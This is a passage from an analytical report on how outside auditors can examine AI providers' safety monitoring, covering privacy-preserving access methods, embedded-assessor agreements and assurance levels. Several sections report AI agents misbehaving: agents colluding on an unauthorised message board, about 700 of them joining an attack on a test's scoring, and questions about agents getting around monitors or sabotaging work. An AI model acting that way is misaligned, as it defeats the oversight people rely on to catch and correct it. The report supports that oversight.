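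Two auditors in such a room would need about two weeks to read 3,000 conversations at three minutes each. They would see the full text, so they could judge whether a reviewer had made a sensible decision. But the activity log would show the provider which cases interested them, so they should either open many ordinary files as well or agree with the provider that nobody on its safety team sees the log until the audit is over.

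Not everyone on the audit team needs this access. The same paper proposes that general auditors read policies and board papers on ordinary company systems while a few technical specialists use the clean room. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some material with only part of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Having fewer people read private conversations reduces the intrusion, but the other auditors then have to trust their colleagues' account of files they can't open. At least two people should therefore see every record that matters to the conclusion.

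A company can also limit how long access lasts and how many requests an assessor may make. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Limiting requests prevents bulk copying but also limits the sample size, so the auditor should work out how many records the test needs before agreeing to the limit.

### Sending the question to the data

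Auditors can answer many questions without anyone reading a conversation. To find out how long alerts wait for review, for example, an auditor needs only two timestamps per alert. The auditor could write a short program to calculate the delays, and the provider could run it on its own servers and return the result.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, has tried the approach with LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The trial was a project of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies against extremist content online. A researcher first receives invented data with the same structure as the real records and writes code that works on it. The company inspects the code, runs it on the real data and releases the results. Outside researchers used this method to study the platforms' recommendation systems without receiving users' records.

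The auditor has to trust that the company ran the code unaltered on all the records. The company's staff also learn exactly what the auditor is testing. As the WildChat trials showed, a question that works on practice data can fail on real data, so the auditor should check some individual results in the clean room.

Secure hardware reduces how much an auditor has to trust the provider. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. An auditor could load secret test cases into the enclave, the provider could load its classifier, and neither would see the other's material. OpenMined has tested this kind of set-up with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model and harmless test data in place of real secrets. The auditor still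 has to trust the chip's maker, and the signed statement doesn't show whether the provider loaded all of its records.

### Adding noise to the numbers

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics that limits what anyone can learn about a single person. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, so that the result would look almost the same with or without any one account. The formal rule, for every possible result and any one account, is

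probability of the result with the account ≤ e^ε × probability without it

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

Suppose a provider flagged 412 accounts for violent threats last month and sets ε at 0.5. One account can change the count by at most 1, so the provider would usually add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The published figure would then have a 95% chance of falling between 406 and 418. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, any given result is at most 1.65 times as likely with a particular person in the data as without them. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that this person had been flagged could raise that estimate to at most 62% after seeing the figure.

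Noise of this size matters little for a total of 412. But if the provider flagged only three accounts for weapons research, the published figure could easily be anything from −3 to 9. Each additional question also uses up some of the privacy protection. An auditor who wanted 100 different counts under the same overall ε of 0.5 would, in the simplest scheme, have to give each an ε of 0.005. The noise could then easily reach about 600 in either direction, which is more than the 412 being reported.

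Noise is therefore most likely to hide the rare, serious cases that matter most in an audit. It makes more sense for the auditor to see the exact figures in confidence and for the provider to add noise only to the version it publishes. Written descriptions are harder to protect with noise, so Tamkin and colleagues used layers of practical safeguards for Clio instead. Annamalai and colleagues cite a system, Urania, that does offer formal privacy guarantees.

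### Summaries made by AI, and logs that reveal changes

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. A model could read all 1,000 files on violent threats and report what the reviewer recommended in each case, who made the decision and whether the file gives a reason. The auditor would then ask to read the 40 files where the recommendation and decision differ.

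Clio's summaries sometimes left out requests made in long conversations, so the auditor should also read a random sample of files in which the model found nothing odd. Clio also tended to overstate harm. Anthropic found that it could describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", so an auditor shouldn't report a count of bad decisions based only on a model's descriptions. The auditor should also choose the prompt and preferably use a model from another developer, run on the provider's servers so that the files stay there.

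All these routes rely on unaltered records. A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible. Software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Each night, the provider sends the auditor the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the log's contents.

If OpenAI had kept its case notes in such a log, an auditor could tell whether anyone had edited the June 2025 notes on the Tumbler Ridge attacker after the shooting. The log couldn't show whether the notes were honest when the reviewer wrote them, or whether anyone discussed the case by phone without logging it.

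### Internal auditors as go-betweens

A company's own audit team can read all the data without any of it leaving the company. The company gives the team some independence by having it report to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three ways of staffing such a team.

An in-house team knows the systems and can follow up on repairs for years, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A fully outsourced team looks more independent and is quick to set up, but it requires the most sharing of sensitive data, and the firm may also be selling the company other services. In a mixed arrangement, an internal head of audit sets the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Internal staff can keep the most sensitive records and answer the specialists' detailed questions about them.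 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks largely this way, relying on the company's answers rather than inspecting the underlying evidence.

The paper favours the mixed arrangement. This seems right for monitoring, because few professional auditors can test a classifier and few machine-learning specialists know how to test a control. But TD Bank's internal auditors correctly reported weaknesses for years while little changed, and the public heard nothing. An outside auditor can use an internal team's work to examine more than it could alone, provided it repeats some of the tests on the original records and publishes a conclusion.

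| Route | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio-style totals | Topics and counts | Individual cases, small groups | The provider and its models |
| Reading on the premises | Full records, for a limited time | Records the provider didn't load | The provider, to supply every file |
| Small cleared team | Full records, for a few people | Everything, from the other auditors | The cleared colleagues |
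| Queries on the provider's servers | Calculated answers | The underlying text | The provider, to run the code on all the data |
| Secure hardware | Answers from a program the chip has identified | Text, classifier and test cases | The chip's maker; the provider, for the input |
| Differential privacy | Slightly wrong totals | Any one person's effect; rare cases | Whoever adds the noise |
| AI summaries | A model's account of each file | Whatever the model left out | The model and whoever wrote its prompt |
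| Tamper-evident logs | Whether an entry has changed | The contents, unless shared separately | The provider, to record events truthfully |
| Internal audit | Findings and selected evidence | Records kept within the company | The internal team and the board |

### Facebook's missing users

The provider supplies the data in almost every row of the table. A case from social-media research shows how this can go wrong even when nobody intends to deceive.

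Social Science One, a partnership between academics and Facebook that began in 2018, gave researchers a huge dataset on the web links people had viewed and shared. Facebook protected the data with differential privacy, and researchers used it to study misinformation. In September 2021 the New York Times reported that the US data left out about half of Facebook's users in the country. It included only people whose activity had made their political leanings clear, although Facebook had told researchers that it included everyone. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

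The omission went unnoticed for well over a year, even though the researchers were experts and had every reason to look closely. Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, discovered it when he compared the data with a separate Facebook report on its most-viewed content and the numbers didn't match. More sophisticated analysis of the dataset alone would probably not have helped, since a file of politically active users can be internally consistent.

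An auditor could look for such gaps in several ways. The simplest is Giglietto's method of comparing the total with an independent figure, such as the server count. The auditor could also send harmless conversations through ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the data, or look for the accounts of ten volunteers, with their permission. If half of all accounts were missing at random, the chance of finding all ten would be 1 in 1,024. But Facebook's missing users were not a random half, so the volunteers would need to use different products and languages and have different kinds of contract.

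The provider could give the auditor a fingerprint of the complete list of conversation identifiers before the auditor picks random positions from that list. This would help prevent deliberate selection, because removing a conversation later would change the fingerprint. The audit would still miss any conversation that was never on the list.

### What the law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider can let an outside auditor read personal data only if it has a legal basis. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in having its safety controls checked, and that this interest outweighs the intrusion. A statutory duty would be a firmer basis, but the duty must come from EU or member-state law, so the Illinois audit requirement wouldn't qualify. Sharing conversations about health, religion or sex life needs a further justification. The auditor should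 always receive only the personal data the test requires, so timestamps and counts are preferable wherever they are enough.

These data protection rules don't apply to truly anonymous data. Anthropic uses draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board to test whether anyone could single out a person in the data it releases, link the data to records held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. Group counts may pass, but a conversation with the name removed often won't, because the remaining details can identify the person. For example, a nurse's complaint might still describe her clinic and her village.

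Providers also have to keep their promises to users. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the company may share aggregate insights with outsiders. That wording doesn't obviously cover an auditor reading conversations in a clean room. A provider that expects audits should say so beforehand in its privacy policy and its contracts with business customers.

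Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further and gives researchers a right to data. They can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU or how well the platform reduces them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. This is better than letting the provider define the minimum, because the provider has to offer an alternative and the regulator decides. But a researcher's study is not an audit opinion, and Article 40 covers only the very large services that the Act already requires to have yearly audits.

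An American copyright case has tested how far user privacy limits the disclosure of chat logs to outsiders. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the model uses their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that ended that September. In November she ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, and offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant ones. She refused, finding that users were sufficiently protected because identifying details were removed and a court order restricted how the logs could be used. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

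The orders rest on the rules for evidence in a lawsuit, so they give auditors no rights. But they weaken the claim that no outsider can safely see conversations. The dispute over searching also resembles the Social Science One problem, because if OpenAI had selected the relevant conversations, the publishers would have had to trust its search terms. The preservation order is a less comfortable precedent, because it made OpenAI keep conversations that users believed they had deleted. An audit shouldn't need such broad preservation, since the provider would have to keep only the sampled records.

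### Which route fits which question?

The auditor can measure coverage without anyone reading a message, by querying the provider's servers for how many conversations each product handled and how many the classifiers examined. The same method works for reviewers' workload, alert delays and the time between a ban and the closing of other accounts.

Measuring recall requires more intrusion. Planted test cases expose no real user, and an enclave could keep them secret from the provider's engineers until the test is over. But a small cleared team also has to read the real messages in the random sample of unflagged conversations on the premises. The team can use Clio-style groups to find where the classifiers flag suspiciously little, though the recall figure should come from the team's own reading.

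The log of changes to the detection rules should ideally be tamper-evident. The exact thresholds can stay in the clean room. In the published report, auditors can write, for example, that an engineer loosened a rule in March without approval, and leave out the old and new settings.

The public can see yearly totals of flags, bans and referrals, with noise added where the totals are large enough to remain useful. Internal auditors can repeat the simpler queries every month, so that failures in the monitoring program are found and fixed before the outside auditor returns.

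An auditor can assess a company's decision not to call the police only by reading the full case file alongside similar cases from the same month. The auditor, not the company, must pick those cases.

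## What have outside reviews of AI providers' monitoring found so far?

In 2026 several AI providers let outsiders examine how they monitor their own AI agents, but nobody appears to have published an outside review of how a provider monitors its customers. METR carried out or took part in nearly all of the year's reviews. Two of the reviews METR lists directly tested a company's monitoring, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The other two in this table covered monitoring as part of a wider question.

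| Review | Question | Access and time | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February | What risks do agents pose inside these companies? | The best internal models, and non-public information on how the companies use and monitor AI | A public report, and private ones |
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, published in March | Does part of the system withstand attack? | One person for three weeks | A public post |
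| OpenAI's agent monitoring, July to August | How much does it examine, and could agents get around it? | Two people for three weeks; code, documents and some staff | A public summary, and a 61-page private report |
| The Hugging Face attack, published in August | What did the agents do, and why? | Three people for six days on site | A detailed public report |

### How much agent traffic could OpenAI's monitors reach?

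METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA, they wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitoring. They estimated that 75 to 94% of the traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong was eligible for monitoring. The testers also found new weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

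The estimate seems to be the only outside measurement of any AI provider's coverage. The share of tasks that the monitors could not reach could be anywhere from 6% to 25%. If OpenAI's agents ran 1,000,000 tasks in a week, between 60,000 and 250,000 of them would have had no monitor. If the monitors examined every task they could reach and caught 80% of the misbehaviour there, and misbehaviour were equally common in monitored and unmonitored tasks, OpenAI would catch between 60% and 75% of the total.

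The percentage also depends on the unit counted, as it did at TD Bank. One task can take an agent two minutes and another two days, so counting tasks could give quite a different result from counting actions. The estimate covers only the stronger models, so it leaves out OpenAI's older agents.

The estimate was also out of date when it was published. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers published on 22 October but assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The estimate therefore neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's later, broader claims about its monitoring.

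OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The fixes may well be real, but an auditor would want to repeat the tests, because TD Bank's management spent years promising fixes that its reviewers later found unfinished.

### A 61-page report and a short summary

The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and question some of its technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it.

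In some earlier reviews, the outside researchers could themselves disclose what a company had redacted. This time they could not, though The Straits Times reported that they expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much the omissions matter. For example, the private report might break down the missing 6 to 25% by department. The published range would be the same whether most of the gap came from agents that tidy up spreadsheets, which would be minor, or from agents that train new models, which would be alarming.

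These terms can reasonably be defended, because a precise map of unmonitored traffic could help someone exploit it. METR and Redwood also said the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which summarises a CNBC report. They were testing a way to give outsiders deep access to a company's systems, and the test seems to have gone well. OpenAI learned of problems it could fix, and the public got a coverage figure that no provider had volunteered. But the pilot does little to show whether OpenAI's monitoring is adequate now.

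### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had better publishing terms but much less time for the amount of material. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI to form an independent view of what the agents had done. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

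They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

Even if all three investigators worked eight hours a day for all six days, they would have had 144 hours in total, or about seven seconds for each message or file. So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reported.

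This affects the finding about why the agents attacked more than it affects the counts, so that finding deserves more caution. Counting how many agents posted on a message board is fairly mechanical, and a person can check the count with a simple query. Working out the agents' motive means interpreting long chains of reasoning, and an overconfident AI reader could easily settle on a neat explanation too soon.

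The investigation was also narrow in scope, covering 26 June to 13 July and focusing mainly on the last week, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It left out earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour and did not audit the staff and systems that should have caught it. They had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough, and their report came too early to cover the company's October replay test.

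Outsiders still learned a good deal from those six days, and noze points out that the report contained figures missing from the companies' own accounts. The team took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but METR could state publicly that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. Readers have no such statement for the July monitoring exercise.

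### Reviewing what Anthropic writes about itself

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. The assessment most relevant to monitoring concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, and METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February text and then a revision it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision, and promised to update its review if any differences affected its opinions.

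For that review, METR (2026) used non-public evidence from Anthropic, the model's published documentation, outside research and its own measurements of what the model could do. How well an agent could hide sabotage depends on its skill as well as on the monitoring, so METR could compare those measurements with Anthropic's account. But METR relied largely on the company's answers about the monitoring itself.

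In August, Anthropic published a longer report covering three kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of the section on this risk on 20 October and a review of the section on automated AI research on 5 November.

In reviews like these, METR can find faults that Anthropic's staff have stopped noticing in an argument. It can also ask for missing numbers, such as the percentage Anthropic meant when it said it monitored "most" high-risk internal use. If Anthropic replied "88%", METR would need the logs to confirm it.

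A direct test provides some of the evidence that a review of documents lacks. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems, and METR published its account on 26 March. The test provided useful evidence about the system in the spring, but Anthropic's August report covered the period up to mid-July, and both the monitors and the models had probably changed by then. An auditor would want the test and the report to cover the same months.

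METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used a similar mix of evidence. METR got access to each company's most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, so it could test the model's abilities itself. The companies supplied the information about how they used and monitored their agents. The pilot's main advantage was breadth, because METR put the same questions to four competitors. If three of them had logged all agent activity and the fourth hadn't, METR would have been well placed to notice.

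### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, moving from single exercises towards a programme of embedded assessors. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a provider with access to some of its internal systems and staff. OpenAI will give the four organisations access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

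| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
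| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers at OpenAI, using Goodfire's tools for analysing a model's internal workings |

METR's assessment is the most promising for measuring recall. According to OpenAI's post, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will have the transcripts and monitoring records from the same training run, so it could estimate how much misbehaviour went undetected by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors did not flag. No outsider appears to have published such an estimate for any provider. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but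 a result from one training run would not necessarily hold for OpenAI's everyday coding agents.

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of the monitoring itself, but haven't settled its scope. It would be an obvious time to check the summer's fixes and update the coverage estimate.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that tough tests do not provoke such subversion, that none has occurred in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect it in a model's reasoning. The last claim matters a great deal for any monitoring that relies on the chain of thought. The third would be very hard to prove, because even if Apollo searched a large number of transcripts and found nothing, there might be rare cases in those it did not search.

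Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI runs on its models rather than OpenAI's monitoring, but its published terms are the most detailed of the four. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who work there. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

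Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. Outsiders can test released models to some extent but have no access to internal ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a public model and badly on its unreleased successor, it could publish only the first result. The board's committee would get the complete findings, so both results would reach someone outside the company's management.

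Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps debug a training run would be a poor choice to audit that run later.

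### Is this "employee-like access"?

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

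The omission of Slack matters because its messages would be one of the best sources for an auditor of monitoring. An engineer who switches off a noisy alert might never write a formal report about it, but would quite likely mention it in a message to a colleague. An auditor who sees only documents OpenAI has selected would have to suspect that the alert had been switched off, then find the change in the configuration logs.

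Access to staff has similar limits. Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't authorised approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would presumably make employees hesitate to report something awkward about a manager.

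Publication also depends on the company. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Suppose an engineer says that alerts from one group of servers went unread for two weeks. If OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo would have to find evidence in the alert records, which might be outside the agreed scope. If it couldn't, it could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited its conclusions.

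Requiring corroboration is sensible, since engineers can be wrong and financial auditors aren't allowed to rely on inquiry alone either. But OpenAI controls both the attestation and much of the access Apollo would need to do without one. Apollo's right to describe those limits is a safeguard, because readers will at least know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

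ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's argument that public reporting by independent assessors gives people a clearer view of the risks, and that deep access lets assessors find failures the company had not anticipated. OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the list.

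AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals, which is a fair concern because assessors such as METR work with several competitors at once. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks give OpenAI good reason to vet people and keep its data on its own devices, but they don't explain why it should choose which employees an assessor may question. An assessor who has passed vetting and signed a confidentiality agreement could keep an unapproved conversation secret just as well as an approved one.

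Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, goes further, arguing that no investigation is truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. Almost no voluntary review would meet that standard. The Hugging Face investigation wouldn't, though the public still learned a lot from it. thezvi takes a more moderate view. He is glad that OpenAI has voluntarily let in credible organisations, but thinks the company has not kept Altman's promise. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an audit under the Illinois law would have to do.

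In an October proposal, METR said independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November post that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour in that proposal. METR can investigate the largest training run thoroughly without learning whether that run is typical.

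### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on talking to staff have drawn more suspicion because of a dispute a few weeks earlier. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

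Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

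OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not describe the violations. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled information outside established procedures. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

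The public record doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to brief outside investigators could break a rule about what he may show them, especially if the rule is vague. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. An outsider could check that only by comparing the materials with OpenAI's policy at the time.

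Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact without a public explanation has a reason to say less to the next assessor. The three warned of this in their letter and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. KJZZ reported that OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced the four agreements, so the fear that it would use the firings as a pretext to drop METR has not come true.

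The new rules on staff interviews could give employees some protection. A researcher whom OpenAI has authorised to speak with Apollo faces less risk than one who has to guess what is allowed. But the rules don't protect an employee who knows about a problem and isn't on the list of authorised staff. British law, by contrast, requires employees to answer a financial auditor's questions.

Balesni later described seeing, during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

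### Nobody has reviewed the monitoring of customers

All the published reviews concern models or a provider's own agents. METR's list of publications includes no review of how any company detects misuse by customers. METR reviewed two of the three main risk assessments in Anthropic's August report, but its list shows no review of the third. That assessment covers chemical and biological weapons, where misuse by customers presumably matters most.

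OpenAI's programmes don't fill the gap. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, meant to confirm or add to the evidence for claims about the models' capabilities and safeguards. The first embedded assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. An assessor could complete any of the four without learning how many human reviewers OpenAI employs or how they decide whether to ban a user.

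The closest outside work is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's review of OpenAI's protocols and Common Sense Media's test of alerts to parents. The review has apparently not led to a published report, and the test covered one small part of escalation.

The imbalance probably has several causes. The Hugging Face attack made agents the urgent subject, and METR, Redwood and Apollo specialise in models that act against their developers' wishes. Privacy is also less of an obstacle to reviewing internal agents, because their records consist mostly of the company's own code and experiments, whereas customers' conversations contain other people's secrets. A provider may also find it less embarrassing to admit that its agents misbehaved in a test than to admit that its reviewers dismissed a dangerous user.

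A first review of customer monitoring could still be modeled on the summer's exercise at OpenAI. Two people with three weeks, access to the code and permission to question some engineers could estimate coverage from server counts alone. Even with a range as wide as 75 to 94%, outsiders would know more than they do today about how much customer traffic a provider examines.

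## How far can an auditor's conclusion be relied on?

Two people working for three weeks produced the estimate that OpenAI could monitor 75 to 94% of its stronger agents' traffic. If a team with a year and the right to open any record had published the same range, readers would have had good reason to trust it more. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to show readers how much work went into a conclusion.

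### Four levels of assurance

At the lower two levels, an auditor can catch mistakes but is much less likely to catch fraud. At the upper two, the auditor also tests whether the company is lying. The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model through its API, some internal documents, a few key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
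| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | Sloppiness; gaps between policy and practice where the auditor looked | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, record or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, or tampering with the auditor's own monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
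| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues illustrate the levels mainly with conclusions about models and training runs. For usage monitoring at a hypothetical provider, an AAL-1 auditor could write:

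> Between 1 and 19 March we sent 50 harmful test conversations through the API, and the provider's alert log recorded 45 of them. The provider told us that the same classifiers examine its other products, but we did not test this.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, and could say something about the staff as well:

> From January to June, classifiers examined 97% of conversations in the app and the API, according to server records that we checked. Reviewers had followed the written criteria in 188 of the 200 escalation files we chose. We assume that the areas we did not sample are similar and that nobody deliberately hid records from us.

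After two years of AAL-3 work, the auditor could drop the assumption about sampling:

> Since January 2027 we have had continuous access to traffic counts, rule changes and case files for every product. No product ran without monitoring for more than a day. The monitoring caught 450 of our 500 planted malware requests.

An AAL-4 auditor could also rule out a determined attempt to cheat:

> Signed hardware records account for every server that ran the provider's models this year. They confirm that no customer traffic bypassed the monitoring, even allowing for attempts to deceive us.

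With each higher assurance level, an auditor can make much firmer statements about coverage, but statements about recall improve less. An honest provider can still miss a kind of misuse that nobody has imagined, and the rule of three limits an AAL-4 auditor as much as any other. A high assurance level therefore doesn't imply a high detection rate, and an auditor could conclude at AAL-4 that the monitoring is very poor.

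### Was AAL-2 ready by mid-2026?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Work resembling AAL-1 existed before they wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested early versions of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said outside evaluators used its API and could publish after the company had reviewed their text.

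They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property and auditors standardised their methods. Two projects at OpenAI have partly met the AAL-2 standard. The two researchers there that summer could read code and question staff, which is close to AAL-2 access, but they had only three weeks, which is an AAL-1 timetable. Apollo's four months, agreed in November, are long enough for AAL-2, but OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview. Neither project appears to carry a formal AAL rating.

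The two preconditions weren't in place either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded assessors may see or how they should report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that companies and assessors were still arguing about trade secrets in October. So the 2026 date appears to have been missed in practice, even if such an audit was technically possible. AAL-3 seems unachievable by early 2027 because it requires an auditor who has authority to examine any decision and isn't paid by the company.

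### What the audit report has to state

Suppose the AAL-2 auditor publishes the 97% coverage figure. Readers also need something like this beside it:

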